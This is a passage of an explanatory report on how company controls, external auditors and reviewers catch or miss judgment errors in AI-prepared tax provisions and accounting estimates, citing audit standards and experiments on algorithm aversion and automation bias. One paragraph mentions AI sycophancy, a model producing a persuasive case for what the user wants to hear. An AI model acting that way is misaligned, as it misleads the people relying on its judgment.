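A company can also compare its past estimates with actual results. If a subsidiary forecast a profit in each of the last four years and lost money every time, its fifth forecast deserves little weight. Emett and colleagues recommend this comparison for AI forecasts. In one of their examples, the company retrains or rolls back a sales forecasting model when its forecasts miss actual results by more than a set tolerance for two periods in a row. With annual forecasts, it would take at least two years to trigger that response.

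The method would fail in the allowance example for a different reason. The AI system relied on the group's profits and never forecast the subsidiary's. Because the group did make a profit, the comparison would make the system look accurate. Return-to-provision adjustments would not reveal the error either, since the subsidiary's tax return is the same with or without an allowance.

Before anyone relies on the AI system, a company can test it on a set of cases whose answers experts have agreed on, then repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. This works well for finding a rule that the system consistently misapplies. A single case about a loss-making subsidiary in a profitable group might have exposed the error behind the missing allowance.

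An error that occurs only some of the time is harder to find. Suppose the system mishandles 5% of cases like this one, and the errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 20 test cases right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With 60 cases, the chance falls to about 5%. Few companies are likely to have 60 carefully worked cases for each kind of tax judgment.

Test cases also need to resemble the real work. In another illustrative case from Emett and colleagues, a legal team finds that its AI tool extracts termination clauses accurately from clean PDFs but much less accurately from scanned faxes. Test cases for a tax system would probably also be tidy, with all the relevant facts included. They could show that the system responds correctly when given the fact that a subsidiary has lost its main customer, but not that it would detect the loss itself.

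### The controls compared

No one seems to have published detection rates for these controls by type of error, so most entries below are based on reasoning about what each control compares. The last column gives the exceptions.

| Control | Arithmetic error | Misread rule | Unsupported assumption | Missing $18m allowance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation and reconciliation | Usually catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Follows from the figures in the example |
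| Automated system checks | Often catches | Catches if someone programmed the rule | Rarely catches | Catches with a rule for repeated losses | Reasoning |
| Variance analysis | Catches if it breaks a pattern | Misses if repeated | Misses if repeated | Misses | Reasoning, with an illustrative case from Emett and colleagues |
| Checklist | Rarely catches | Depends on the questions | Depends on the questions | Misses with a general question | Reasoning |
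| Management review of group totals | Sometimes catches | Rarely catches | Rarely catches | Misses | PCAOB staff guidance and reasoning |
| Management review of each subsidiary | Sometimes catches | Catches if the reviewer knows the rule | Often catches | Probably catches | PCAOB staff guidance and reasoning |
| Independent estimate | Usually catches | Catches unless both preparers misread it | Catches unless both share it | Probably catches | Reasoning |
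| Specialist review | Rarely catches | Usually catches, within the specialist's brief | Often catches | Catches if the brief covers use of the losses | One inspection case from the PCAOB for assumptions; otherwise reasoning |
| Comparison with outcomes | Sometimes catches | Rarely catches | Often catches, but late | Misses | Reasoning |
| Test cases | Catches if it recurs | Often catches if it recurs | Rarely catches | Catches the tendency if a similar case is in the set | Reasoning, with an illustrative case from Emett and colleagues |

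The entries for management review are probably the least certain, because they depend so much on the individual reviewer. The cheapest controls, which companies can run on every figure, are good at catching arithmetic errors but bad at catching judgment errors. The controls that catch judgment errors better need scarce people or extra work.

### Evidence from disclosed weaknesses

Studies of material weaknesses offer some indirect evidence on how tax controls perform in practice. *An Examination of Tax-Related Restatements, Aggressive Tax Reporting, and Tax-Related Material Weaknesses*, a conference paper, found that companies with tax-related weaknesses were more likely to have tax-related restatements. This was true for errors and for irregularities, where management may have used its discretion improperly. The result is consistent with good tax controls preventing errors, but part of it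 may be circular. AS 2201 treats a restatement that corrects a material misstatement as an indicator of a material weakness, so a restatement can itself lead a company to report one.

*Material Weaknesses in Tax-Related Internal Controls and Last Chance Earnings Management* found that companies with weak tax controls were more likely to adjust their tax expense to manage earnings, both upward and downward, and that fixing the weakness made this harder. The effect was concentrated in the first years of the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements. The study examined deliberate choices, so it doesn't measure how often controls catch honest mistakes, but it does suggest that better controls restrict what a company can do with a subjective tax figure.

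More seriously, companies often report that their controls work when they do not. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose original misstatements could be linked to control weaknesses. According to their summary of the study, only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and the share declined over time. The others, along with their auditors, had reported that controls were effective. Companies can report a material weakness without first finding a misstatement, because under AS 2201 a weakness can be material even when the accounts are right.

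Rice and Weber later examined a larger sample with Biyu Wu, as described in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 acknowledged when they restated that their controls had been weak. So about 30% of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness had done so before they restated, which is close to the earlier result.

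Some of these companies may have known about their weaknesses and kept quiet. Rice and Weber found that larger companies and those that needed outside capital were less likely to report existing weaknesses. The later study found that companies that had reported weaknesses early were more likely to face lawsuits and lose senior managers after a restatement. So the 32.4% does not measure how often companies notice that their controls are weak. It is also not a detection rate for errors, because every company in the sample had published wrong accounts, which leaves out errors that controls stopped before publication. Rice and Weber cautioned that the results might not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement.

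Companies' own testing seems to have been a poor way to find weak controls, at least at first. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham studied samples from several audit firms in 2004 and 2005, when the testing requirement was new. According to Bentley University's *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls*, they found that auditors rather than management detected 72% of control deficiencies. Management often rated the deficiencies it did find as less severe than the auditor did. Companies have had two decades to improve, so the current share could be quite different.

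Given these findings, a clean report on internal control is weak evidence that the company would catch a judgment error in an AI-prepared provision. An auditor or investor would learn more from checking whether anyone had separately assessed the subsidiary's future profits.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

The guidance by Emett and colleagues, which COSO released in February 2026, is not binding. It divides the uses of generative AI into eight types, from extracting data to helping people write. Much of it concerns data, access and system changes. Its recommendations include giving each system a named owner, keeping a version history of prompts, separating the people who configure a system from those who review its output, and recording where the data came from.

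These measures could prevent some judgment errors. Version records would help a company work out why the treatment of an item had changed after a vendor's update, and better data connections might have given the AI system data showing the loss of the customer. But a system with current data, proper access rights and a complete log could still apply the group's profits to the wrong entity.

The guidance does address judgment directly, because one of the eight types is "judgment, forecasting and insight generation". For this type, Emett and colleagues recommend that companies:

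- have qualified reviewers for all material output, with formal sign-off
- require citations and record disagreements between reviewers
- test how much the result depends on key assumptions
- compare forecasts with outcomes and with the results of other models
- carry out independent challenge reviews

EY, which employs someone who co-wrote the guidance, interprets this as a shift from checking final outputs toward recording how AI shapes a judgment while the judgment is being made.

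Not all of these measures would catch the missing allowance. The AI system's memo cited the correct more-likely-than-not test, so it would satisfy a citation requirement. Testing the assumptions might not work either. The group could raise or lower its profit forecast by 20% and still conclude that it needed no allowance, because the faulty assumption was that the group's profits counted at all. A qualified reviewer or an independent challenge would be more likely to expose that error, especially if disagreements were recorded and therefore harder for the company to ignore.

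Emett and colleagues distinguish between relying on an AI system and using it. A company relies on the system if a manager approves its work using only the AI output. If an employee repeats the work on all or some of the items, the company is not relying on the system and may need less evidence about the system itself. Their example is matching journal entries with supporting documents, which an employee can easily do again. To repeat a judgment, the employee would have to go back to the subsidiary's customers, forecasts and local tax law. A company that counted a careful reading of the system's memo as repeating the work would overstate how much checking it had done.

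The guidance offers less detail on how to tell whether a judgment is right. Its example for this type is a cash flow model that used outdated payment terms from an old contract. The remedy was to connect the model to a current contract database, which fixes the data but not the reasoning. One of the guidance's suggested metrics is the percentage of decisions with reviewer sign-off, but the PCAOB's staff consider a sign-off little or no evidence of an effective review. If a manager had read and signed the memo on the foreign subsidiary, that metric would have counted the missing allowance as a properly reviewed decision.

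## How external auditors test an estimate

The external auditor sees the provision after the company has approved it and does not have to accept the company's reasoning. Auditors of US listed companies test estimates under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, which defines an estimate broadly enough to include a decision not to record something. An allowance of zero is therefore an estimate, and if the account is significant, the auditor needs evidence for it.

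The auditor starts by learning how the company produces the estimate and where it could go materially wrong. If the company's staff know that an AI system prepared the figure, the auditor should learn this at that stage. AS 2501 then allows the auditor to test the company's process, develop an independent estimate, look at events after the date of the accounts, or combine these approaches. The choice of approach greatly affects whether the auditor catches a judgment error.

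### Testing the company's process

An auditor who tests the process examines the methods, data and significant assumptions behind the figure. The AI system's memo on the $18 million deferred tax asset would pass much of this examination. It cites the right test, and its loss figures agree with the subsidiary's tax returns. The group probably uses the same profit forecast in its other estimates, and AS 2501 requires auditors to look for that kind of consistency.

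Under AS 2501, the auditor should also evaluate whether the company has applied its assumptions in line with the accounting rules, and whether those assumptions fit recent events. Either check could expose the error by leading the auditor to the subsidiary, which needs its own assessment and has just lost its largest customer.

The auditor has to identify the significant assumptions before evaluating them, and the memo states only one, that the group will stay profitable. The wrong assumption, that the group's profits can absorb the subsidiary's losses, isn't written down anywhere. An auditor who worked from the memo could test the profitability assumption thoroughly, find it correct, and never check whether the profits can be used to absorb the losses.

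AI may make this problem worse by making good documentation easy to produce. Weak judgments used to be thinly documented more often, which was itself a warning sign. In *Accounting Research & AI* (2026), the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, warned about over-reliance on AI. One of the biases it mentioned is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. A tax manager who asks a chatbot why the group needs no allowance may get a persuasive argument that it needs none. Under AS 2501, audit evidence includes information that contradicts management, but a memo based on that argument would probably contain little of it.

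Running the AI system again would not help the auditor much, because getting the same answer would show only that the system was consistent.

Process testing works better for finding missing facts. When an assumption depends on what the company intends to do, the auditor should consider its written plans, budgets and minutes. An auditor who read ABC's board minutes might therefore find the early bonus payments that an AI system had missed. If a company has changed its method since last year, the auditor should also find out why. The company could have trouble explaining the change if it came from the vendor updating the model and nobody at the company had decided on it.

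### Developing an independent estimate

To make an independent estimate, the auditor uses "some or all" of his or her own methods, data and assumptions. As with a second estimate inside the company, the result depends on what the auditor starts with. AS 2501 also lets the auditor use the company's assumptions after evaluating whether they are reasonable. An auditor who adopted the group's profit forecast would miss the $18 million again.

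The approach is probably more useful for an estimate like the one in the impairment test, where auditors can at least see the disputed assumption. Raising the growth rate from 2% to 3% eliminated a $10 million write-down, and under AS 2501 such sensitivity is a reason to treat an assumption as significant.

For the company's critical estimates, the auditor should also learn how management tested the effect of different assumptions. In this case, no write-down is needed if growth is at least about 2.6%. An auditor who knew that would have good reason to ask where the AI system got its 3% growth rate, and might discover that it came from one optimistic industry report.

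### Evidence from after year-end

Sometimes the auditor can test an estimate by waiting a few weeks. If the company sold the business unit in February for $120 million, it would struggle to defend a December value of $143 million. The auditor would still have to consider what had changed in between. If a competitor had launched a better product in January, the February price would be weaker evidence of the unit's December value.

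An allowance rarely resolves so quickly. Before the annual report is due, the subsidiary might lose money for two more months, or the group might announce its closure. Either event should make the auditor look again at the $18 million. Otherwise, it could be years before it is obvious that the subsidiary will never use its losses. Waiting is even less useful when an AI system has applied an outdated rule, because nothing that happens in January or February will make the rule look wrong.

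### When the auditor sees the figure and accepts it

An auditor can examine a doubtful figure directly and still accept it. AS 2501 allows the auditor's independent estimate to be a range, as long as the range includes only reasonable outcomes and the evidence supports it. Under AS 2810, the PCAOB's standard on evaluating audit results, a figure inside a well-supported range is generally not a misstatement. If the figure is outside the range, the misstatement is the difference between it and the nearest reasonable figure.

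Suppose the auditor considers any growth rate from 2% to 3% reasonable for the business unit.

| Growth assumption | Value of the unit | Write-down from $135m |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $125.0m | $10.0m |
| 2.5% | $133.3m | $1.7m |
| 3% | $142.9m | None |
| 3.5% | $153.8m | None |

The auditor's range for the write-down is zero to $10 million, so recording no write-down falls within it. That would be true even if the AI system had assumed 3.5% growth. The auditor might object to the assumption, but the accounts would need no correction.

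The assumption could still lead to a missed write-down the next year. If the unit's expected cash fell from $10 million to $9 million and its book value stayed the same, the unit would be worth about $138 million at the AI system's 3.5% growth rate and $129 million at 3%, the highest reasonable rate. The system would again record no write-down, when the unit needed one of at least about $6 million.

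Other errors can remain because they are below the auditor's materiality threshold. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5% of pretax income, which would be $10 million for the group with the missing allowance. An auditor who discovered the $18 million error would normally insist on a correction. But suppose the AI system had recorded a $6 million allowance, and the auditor considered anything from $14 million to $18 million reasonable. The misstatement, measured from the low end of that range, would be $8 million, which is below the threshold, although the true shortfall could be as much as $12 million. The auditor would tell management, which might leave the error uncorrected.

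The auditor also has to consider the context of an error and add it to any others, so the $10 million is not a strict cutoff. But auditors do not have to keep track of misstatements that are "clearly trivial". According to PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, the board's staff are considering guidance on where to set the "clearly trivial" threshold.

Under AS 2501, the auditor should look for bias across all the estimates together as well as in each one, which is a safeguard against many small errors in the same direction. Auditors normally look for management's bias, but the same check could reveal an AI system whose forecasts were always slightly too optimistic.

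### What inspectors find

Audit regulators re-examine a selection of finished audits each year. Ho (2026), in *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey*, reports results from members of the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators in 52 jurisdictions. They inspected 836 audits of listed entities by the six largest accounting networks and found problems in 292 (35%), with an average of 3.3 per affected audit. Accounting estimates and the testing of internal controls were among the most common problem areas.

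A finding means that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support the audit opinion, though the accounts themselves may have been right. The 35% does not apply to audits in general, because regulators pick risky ones to inspect. About 91% of the inspections concerned financial years that ended in 2023 or 2024, so the survey is too early to show much about AI-prepared figures.

The worldwide rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 and then rose each year. In the US, the rate has recently fallen. The PCAOB lists its most serious findings in Part I.A of its inspection reports, which covers audits where the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts or on internal control. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a combined Part I.A rate of 8% for the four largest firms in 2025, down from 20% in 2024.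 Deloitte and EY were each at 5%, PwC at 9% and KPMG at 13%.

That is a surprisingly large improvement in one year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argued that the decline should have slowed as the rate approached zero, but it accelerated. EY's rate had been 37% as recently as the 2023 inspections. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* noted that the PCAOB had a mostly reconstituted board and inspection program. The audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have become less strict, and the rates alone don't show which. Even Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which credited the firms with meaningful progress, cautioned that inspection reports don't comprehensively assess a firm.

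These rates cover whole audits, so they do not show how often auditors fail to test an income tax judgment or a management review properly. However, the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), which compared inspections from 2022 to 2024, included internal-control audits among the areas with recurring deficiencies. An auditor who wrongly trusts a review control may test the figure itself less.

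### How long auditors take to find weak controls

In a 2017 Duke University dissertation, *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk*, Calvin studied how quickly auditors discover material weaknesses. The sample had 8,648 company-years from 1,773 audit clients between late 2004 and 2013. Auditors reported ineffective controls in about 5% of the company-years, and about 3% had materially misstated accounts.

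An auditor who reported a weakness in one year was more likely to report new ones the next year. Those new weaknesses were associated with misstatements in the first year's accounts, which suggests that the weaknesses already existed then and the auditor missed them. The discovery of a misstatement could also have prompted the later report, so Calvin dropped the 128 company-years whose misstatements came to light in the following year.

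Calvin gives the example of the energy company SunEdison. In 2004 its auditor, KPMG, reported a weakness in the process for closing the books. The next year KPMG reported several more, including one in the classification of cash flows. In 2006 SunEdison restated its 2004 accounts because of the cash-flow weakness, which KPMG had found a year late.

Calvin checked whether auditors of a smaller group of companies that had restated their accounts ever reported a weakness in the misstated area. They did so in the same year in only 3.5% to 4% of cases, one year later in 15% to 23%, two years later in 9% and three years later in 6.5%. Calvin summarizes that discovery took up to three years in 30% of cases and longer in 66%.

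The 66% seems to be whatever was left after subtracting the other cases, so it probably includes weaknesses that no auditor reported, and perhaps misstatements with some other cause. It also depends on using the low end of the one-year range. With 23% instead of 15%, about 58% would be left.

Auditors could have acted as Calvin describes without breaking any rules. Under the standards of the time, an auditor who found a weakness "should" adjust the tests of the accounts, which in PCAOB terms is close to mandatory, but only "may" look for more weak controls that year. With a filing deadline approaching, many auditors apparently left that search for the next audit. Consistent with that, the delayed discoveries explained more of the misstatement risk when auditors had 60 days to finish instead of 75.

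The data are old, and the time it takes to find a weak control can differ from how long an error lasts, because an auditor can correct a wrong figure without reporting a weakness. But if a company's weak review of its allowances goes unnoticed for two or three years, the same wrong judgment could get through two or three annual audits. The auditor may also be less likely to question reasoning that passed last year, which is one argument for bringing in a new auditor.

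### What auditors must do when a client uses AI

The most specific US guidance is *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, a practice aid the AICPA issued in October 2026. It helps auditors apply existing standards and adds no requirements. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the aid advises auditors to find out early in the audit how far the client relies on AI. This includes indirect use through other parts of the business, so it should cover a sales department's AI forecast that is later used to support a valuation allowance.

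Auditors should then consider how AI differs from ordinary automation and whether the system's data are accurate, complete and relevant. The practice aid also covers hallucinations, bias, and the difficulty of explaining a model's output. *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) adds that the audit team may need data skills and specialist support as well as knowledge of AI.

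This would help an auditor identify which figures came from an AI system and what data it used. It may not lead the auditor to the missing allowance, because that system had accurate data and cited a real rule. The AICPA plans to add more detailed material on assessing the risk of misstatement and evaluating evidence when a company uses AI, the two areas where an auditor would most need help with such a case.

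Clients may not be ready for these questions. Alkan (2026), a business journalist, writes that audit firms have invested heavily in their own AI tools, but that there is a "readiness gap" in auditing the AI that clients use. In a Grant Thornton survey of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders, 78% lacked full confidence that their organization could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Germany, unlike the US, has a separate standard for auditing AI systems.

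The PCAOB has not adopted an AI standard. It amended its rules on audit evidence and responses to risk for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, but CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* explains that the changes concern technology-assisted analysis in general, not AI specifically. They require auditors to pay closer attention to the reliability of electronic information, which could expose an incomplete data feed but probably not a wrong conclusion drawn from reliable data. The AI-related inspection problems that CalCPA describes concerned audit firms' own tools for spotting unusual journal entries, not judgments that clients had made with AI.

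Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported dozens of letters urging the PCAOB to make AI a priority. Since June, audit firms have been able to ask the board's staff for informal views on how existing standards apply (PCAOB, 2026). The staff also plan guidance on companies' and auditors' use of what the board calls "super intelligence", apparently its term for advanced AI. For now, an auditor testing the missing allowance has to follow AS 2501 the same way whether a tax manager or an AI system made the judgment.

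## How reviewers respond to machine-produced figures

AS 2501 makes no exception for AI-prepared estimates, but reviewers may still treat them differently from a person's work. Psychologists have documented two seemingly opposite tendencies, algorithm aversion (discounting advice because it comes from a machine) and automation bias (accepting machine output without the scrutiny it needs).

Most of the accounting experiments study auditors who get advice from their own firm's AI. An AI-prepared tax provision comes from the client and is the figure the auditor reviews, so the results do not apply to it directly.

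### When the auditor's AI contradicts the client

Auditors often have to choose between a client's estimate and a less favorable one from their own firm's specialists. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors respond differently when the specialist is an AI system. Auditors proposed smaller corrections when the contrary evidence came from AI rather than from a human specialist, particularly when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

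*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, describes an experiment with 170 audit seniors from the Big 4 firms, who had about four years of experience on average. Each played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank's audit. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank's allowance for loan losses was too small and that its earnings were $28 million too high. The dispute was over how to update old appraisals of the property that borrowers had pledged as security. The audit firm had used three price indices, while the bank had used only the two most aggressive. The bank's management was confident in its method and did not want an adjustment.

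The researchers told some participants that the firm's evidence came from human valuation specialists and others that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The reports were otherwise identical, and the firm vouched for both sources. The researchers also varied the bank's process, which either applied market data uniformly to every loan or relied on the judgment of loan officers and credit analysts, who used a mix of methods.

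When the bank's process was uniform, auditors who received evidence from human specialists proposed an average correction of $19.81 million, 71% of the way to their firm's figure. Auditors who received evidence from the AI system proposed only $11.20 million, 40% of the way. When the bank relied on its staff's judgment, the corrections did not clearly differ between human and AI evidence.

Auditors did not seem to consider the AI system illegitimate, since both groups agreed to a similar extent that their firm viewed the source as credible. They also rated the bank's evidence as better when its process was uniform, whoever the specialist was. Their aversion to the AI system appeared only when they decided how much to adjust. The higher rating for the uniform process was unwarranted, because the process left out one price index, which biased the value of every loan.

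The $8.61 million gap under the uniform process is unlikely to be due to chance. The claim that the gap depends on the client's process has weaker support. The researchers excluded 29 participants who misidentified a key detail of the case, and 18 of them were wrong only about the bank's process, one of the two factors being tested. With all 199 participants included, the p-value for that claim rises from 0.02 to 0.16, which is not statistically significant.

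Also, only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that 66% of auditors in a survey by the software vendor Caseware use AI for some functions. Auditors who are more familiar with AI might react differently.

### Whether a better explanation helps

*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 98 audit managers, who averaged about seven years of experience. A fictional insurer had set aside $560 million for claims, and the audit firm's specialist thought it needed $588 million. They disagreed mainly about how much people would drive after the pandemic. Management expected mobility to stay 16% below its historical level, and the specialist expected 10%. Some participants received a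 brief memo from the specialist, and others received the same memo with an extra section on the factors behind the mobility forecast.

The table shows the average correction in both experiments. The possible correction was $28 million each time.

| Experiment and condition | Human specialist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Commerford and colleagues, uniform client process | $19.81m | $11.20m |
| Commerford and colleagues, client staff's judgment | $22.13m | $19.94m |
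| Commerford and Holman, brief explanation | $19.20m | $12.76m |
| Commerford and Holman, detailed explanation | $15.74m | $16.66m |

With the brief memo, the managers showed much the same aversion as the audit seniors, but the gap between the AI and human specialists disappeared with the detailed memo. Commerford and Holman interpret this as more trust in the AI system and less in the human specialist. Neither change was significant on its own at the 5% level, so it is fairly clear that the gap closed but less clear which change closed it. Averaged across the two kinds of specialist, the correction was about $16 million with either memo, so the extra explanation didn't make auditors correct more of the difference overall.

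An AI tool's track record may persuade auditors more than an explanation of how it works. In a doctoral dissertation, *Through the Looking Glass*, Watson (2024) found that participants relied more on an AI tool after seeing information about its past performance. Information about how the tool worked had no significant effect, possibly because the study was too small to detect one. Audit firms could compile a track record for a system that predicts loan defaults, but this would be much harder for one that assesses valuation allowances, because the outcome may not be known for years.

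Explanations also matter when auditors use a data test that a colleague built. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment by Brazel and others. Of the auditors who inherited a test with a memo on how it had been developed, 34% followed up a red flag. That rate was substantially higher than among auditors given little explanation, but lower than among those who had developed the test themselves.

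### Which systems auditors trust more

Auditors also distinguish between kinds of AI. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) compared a system that learns from new data with one that uses fixed rules. *The Accounting Review* later published the study, according to Gies College of Business's *Study* (2025).

In the first experiment, 100 auditors reviewed a patent owned by a fictional oil and gas company. The company had recorded an impairment loss of $13.2 million, and the audit firm's system suggested that the loss should be $10.5 million larger. The system was either the learning or the fixed kind. Forecasts of natural gas prices, an important input, were either fairly steady or volatile and far apart.

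When the forecasts were far apart, auditors proposed an average correction of $6.59 million with the learning system and $4.97 million with the fixed one. The p-value was 0.06 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It would be roughly 0.12 in a two-sided test, so the evidence is suggestive at best. When the forecasts were steady, the average correction was smaller with the learning system ($5.74 million) than with the fixed one ($6.73 million), but that difference could easily be chance. Every participant dealt with an algorithm, so the experiment does not show whether a learning system would overcome the aversion that Commerford and colleagues found.

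The second experiment is closer to how a company prepares its own accounts. Ulla and Commerford recruited online 145 people with business degrees and had them play an accounting manager. Each estimated the patent's value, saw an estimate from the company's AI system that was always 20% lower, and then submitted a final figure. Again, participants gave more weight to the learning system's estimate when uncertainty was high. But they had all made their own estimate first, whereas a tax manager who starts from an AI system's finished draft has no earlier estimate to compare it with.

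Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) offer a more personal explanation of aversion in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* They asked highly experienced auditors to rank their professional skills, and data analytics and IT usually came near the bottom. Some auditors then wrote about their weakest skills and others about their strongest. All of them then assessed a client's aggressive discount rate with advice from a valuation specialist. The specialist had relied more on AI in some cases than in others, but always had the same qualifications and reached the same conclusion.

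Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills discounted advice that relied heavily on AI and considered the specialist who gave it less competent, while those who had written about their strongest skills did neither. In a second experiment, auditors who had reflected on their strengths gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group did. Peecher and colleagues conclude that much of the aversion to AI is self-protection by people who feel their expertise is losing value. Their article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much of the aversion self-protection explains. If they are right, the aversion may fade as auditors become more confident with AI.

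A tool's reputation can also do harm. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors assessed the value of a client's business unit for a goodwill impairment test. (Goodwill is roughly what a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its separate assets.) The researchers planted errors and inconsistent assumptions that made the unit look too valuable. They varied whether they told participants that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too skeptical or not skeptical enough, and whether they described the participants' analytics tool as more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

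Auditors gave too much weight to evidence for the partner's preferred conclusion when they believed that the partner wanted less skepticism and that the tool was sophisticated. The tool had no such effect when the researchers described it as less sophisticated, or when the partner wanted more skepticism. The effect does not require the tool to give a wrong answer. Believing the tool was sophisticated apparently made auditors more comfortable reaching the conclusion that the partner and the client preferred.

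### Managers who moved toward the auditor's AI

The clearest contrary result comes from company managers. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes an experiment by Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie with 115 financial executives, 62% of whom were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. The executives valued a fictional company's patent after seeing the auditor's estimate. The researchers varied whether the company used human specialists or AI in its own reporting, and whether the auditor's estimate came from a person or an AI system.

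When the company in the story used AI, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation if it came from AI, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. When the company did not use AI, the source of the auditor's estimate made little difference. The researchers randomly assigned whether the company used AI, so the result does not depend on AI enthusiasts working at companies that use it.

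Estep points out in Goizueta Business School's *#Expert Research* that accepting these corrections arguably goes against managers' incentive to keep the figures optimistic. *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations* also finds that client managers concede more to a correction based on AI evidence when the amount is within the range they expect. The group with the missing $18 million allowance expected no correction, so this finding may not apply to them.

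Both results are encouraging for errors that an auditor has already found, but managers can accept only the correction that the auditor proposes. If an audit senior has reduced the proposal from about $20 million to $11 million out of distrust of the firm's own AI, a cooperative finance chief will not usually suggest the rest of the correction.

### Automation bias and the loss of skill

There is good evidence from outside accounting that people often leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions for labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. Effort is a serious obstacle in accounting too. A reviewer may be able to approve a tax provision with a signature, but challenging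 it may mean phoning a foreign subsidiary, rebuilding a forecast and delaying the annual report.

These results may not transfer fully to professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The few studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of it. A qualified auditor who could lose their license should therefore do better than an online worker. But expertise is narrow, and an excellent US tax accountant who knows nothing about loss rules in the subsidiary's country is close to a novice on the question that matters for the $18 million.

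Novices seem to be the most exposed. *AI Use in Auditing*, by Seethamraju and Hecimovic, reviews several older studies. In one on tax compliance, novices made harmful decisions in response to a system's prompts, while experienced users did not overreact to them. In another, novices who searched for control weaknesses on their own found more than those who relied on a system. This is worrying because junior staff often do the first detailed checks.

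Over time, experienced auditors may also forget skills they no longer practice, and new ones may never learn them. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite a study in which people who had used a system to do a task could no longer do it once the system was gone. In another, junior auditors who used a restrictive tool felt they were better auditors because the work had become easier. A reviewer who has never built a valuation allowance from scratch will struggle to form an independent expectation of one.

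Seethamraju and Hecimovic also interviewed 14 people, mostly partners and staff at large audit firms. The firms try to limit the loss of skill by using AI for narrow tasks, training staff and keeping most tools optional. But managers who choose not to use a tool have to explain why, which puts some pressure on them to use it. The interviews show what firms intend but can't establish whether auditors' skills are declining, and many of the interviewees had reason to present their firms well.

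*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that when firms require people to verify AI output, the check can become a formality or even strengthen someone's attachment to a mistaken view. An overworked reviewer may learn to do only what the form requires.

### Why the two tendencies do not cancel

It is tempting to conclude that some auditors trust machines too little and others too much, so the errors roughly balance. They would balance only if both tendencies applied to the same machine. Call the client's figure C, the auditor's own estimate A, and the weight the auditor gives to that estimate w, from 0 to 1. The figure the auditor ends up supporting is then:

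C + w × (A − C)

In the loan experiment with the uniform client process, w was about 0.71 when the auditor's estimate came from people and 0.40 when it came from AI. Aversion to the auditor's own AI lowered w. Trust in a client's AI would also lower w, because the auditor would give more credit to C. If such trust cut w by another quarter, from 0.40 to 0.30, the correction would fall from $11.2 million to $8.4 million, leaving $19.6 million of the $28 million difference uncorrected.

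The same weights give a rough idea of how much of the missing allowance the group might record if the auditor's specialist did calculate the full $18 million. At a weight of 0.71, the group would record about $12.7 million, leaving a shortfall of $5.3 million, which is below the auditor's $10 million materiality threshold. At 0.40, it would record $7.2 million, and the remaining $10.8 million shortfall would still be material. Real auditors would probably compromise less, because a rule of foreign tax law leaves less room for negotiation than the value of a building.

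An auditor who trusts the client's AI memo may also never ask for an independent estimate, in which case there is no A and the formula does not apply. Experiments that supply a competing estimate miss this effect because they measure only how much of a known difference auditors correct. For most judgment errors, finding the difference is probably harder than correcting it.

Aversion would help if auditors felt it toward the client's AI. They would then give less credit to C, w would rise, and they might audit an AI-prepared provision more rigorously than one prepared by a person.

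### The situation nobody seems to have tested

Whether auditors trust a client's AI is therefore crucial, but there is almost no direct evidence on it. No published experiment appears to have given auditors the same client estimate while varying whether a person or an AI system prepared it.

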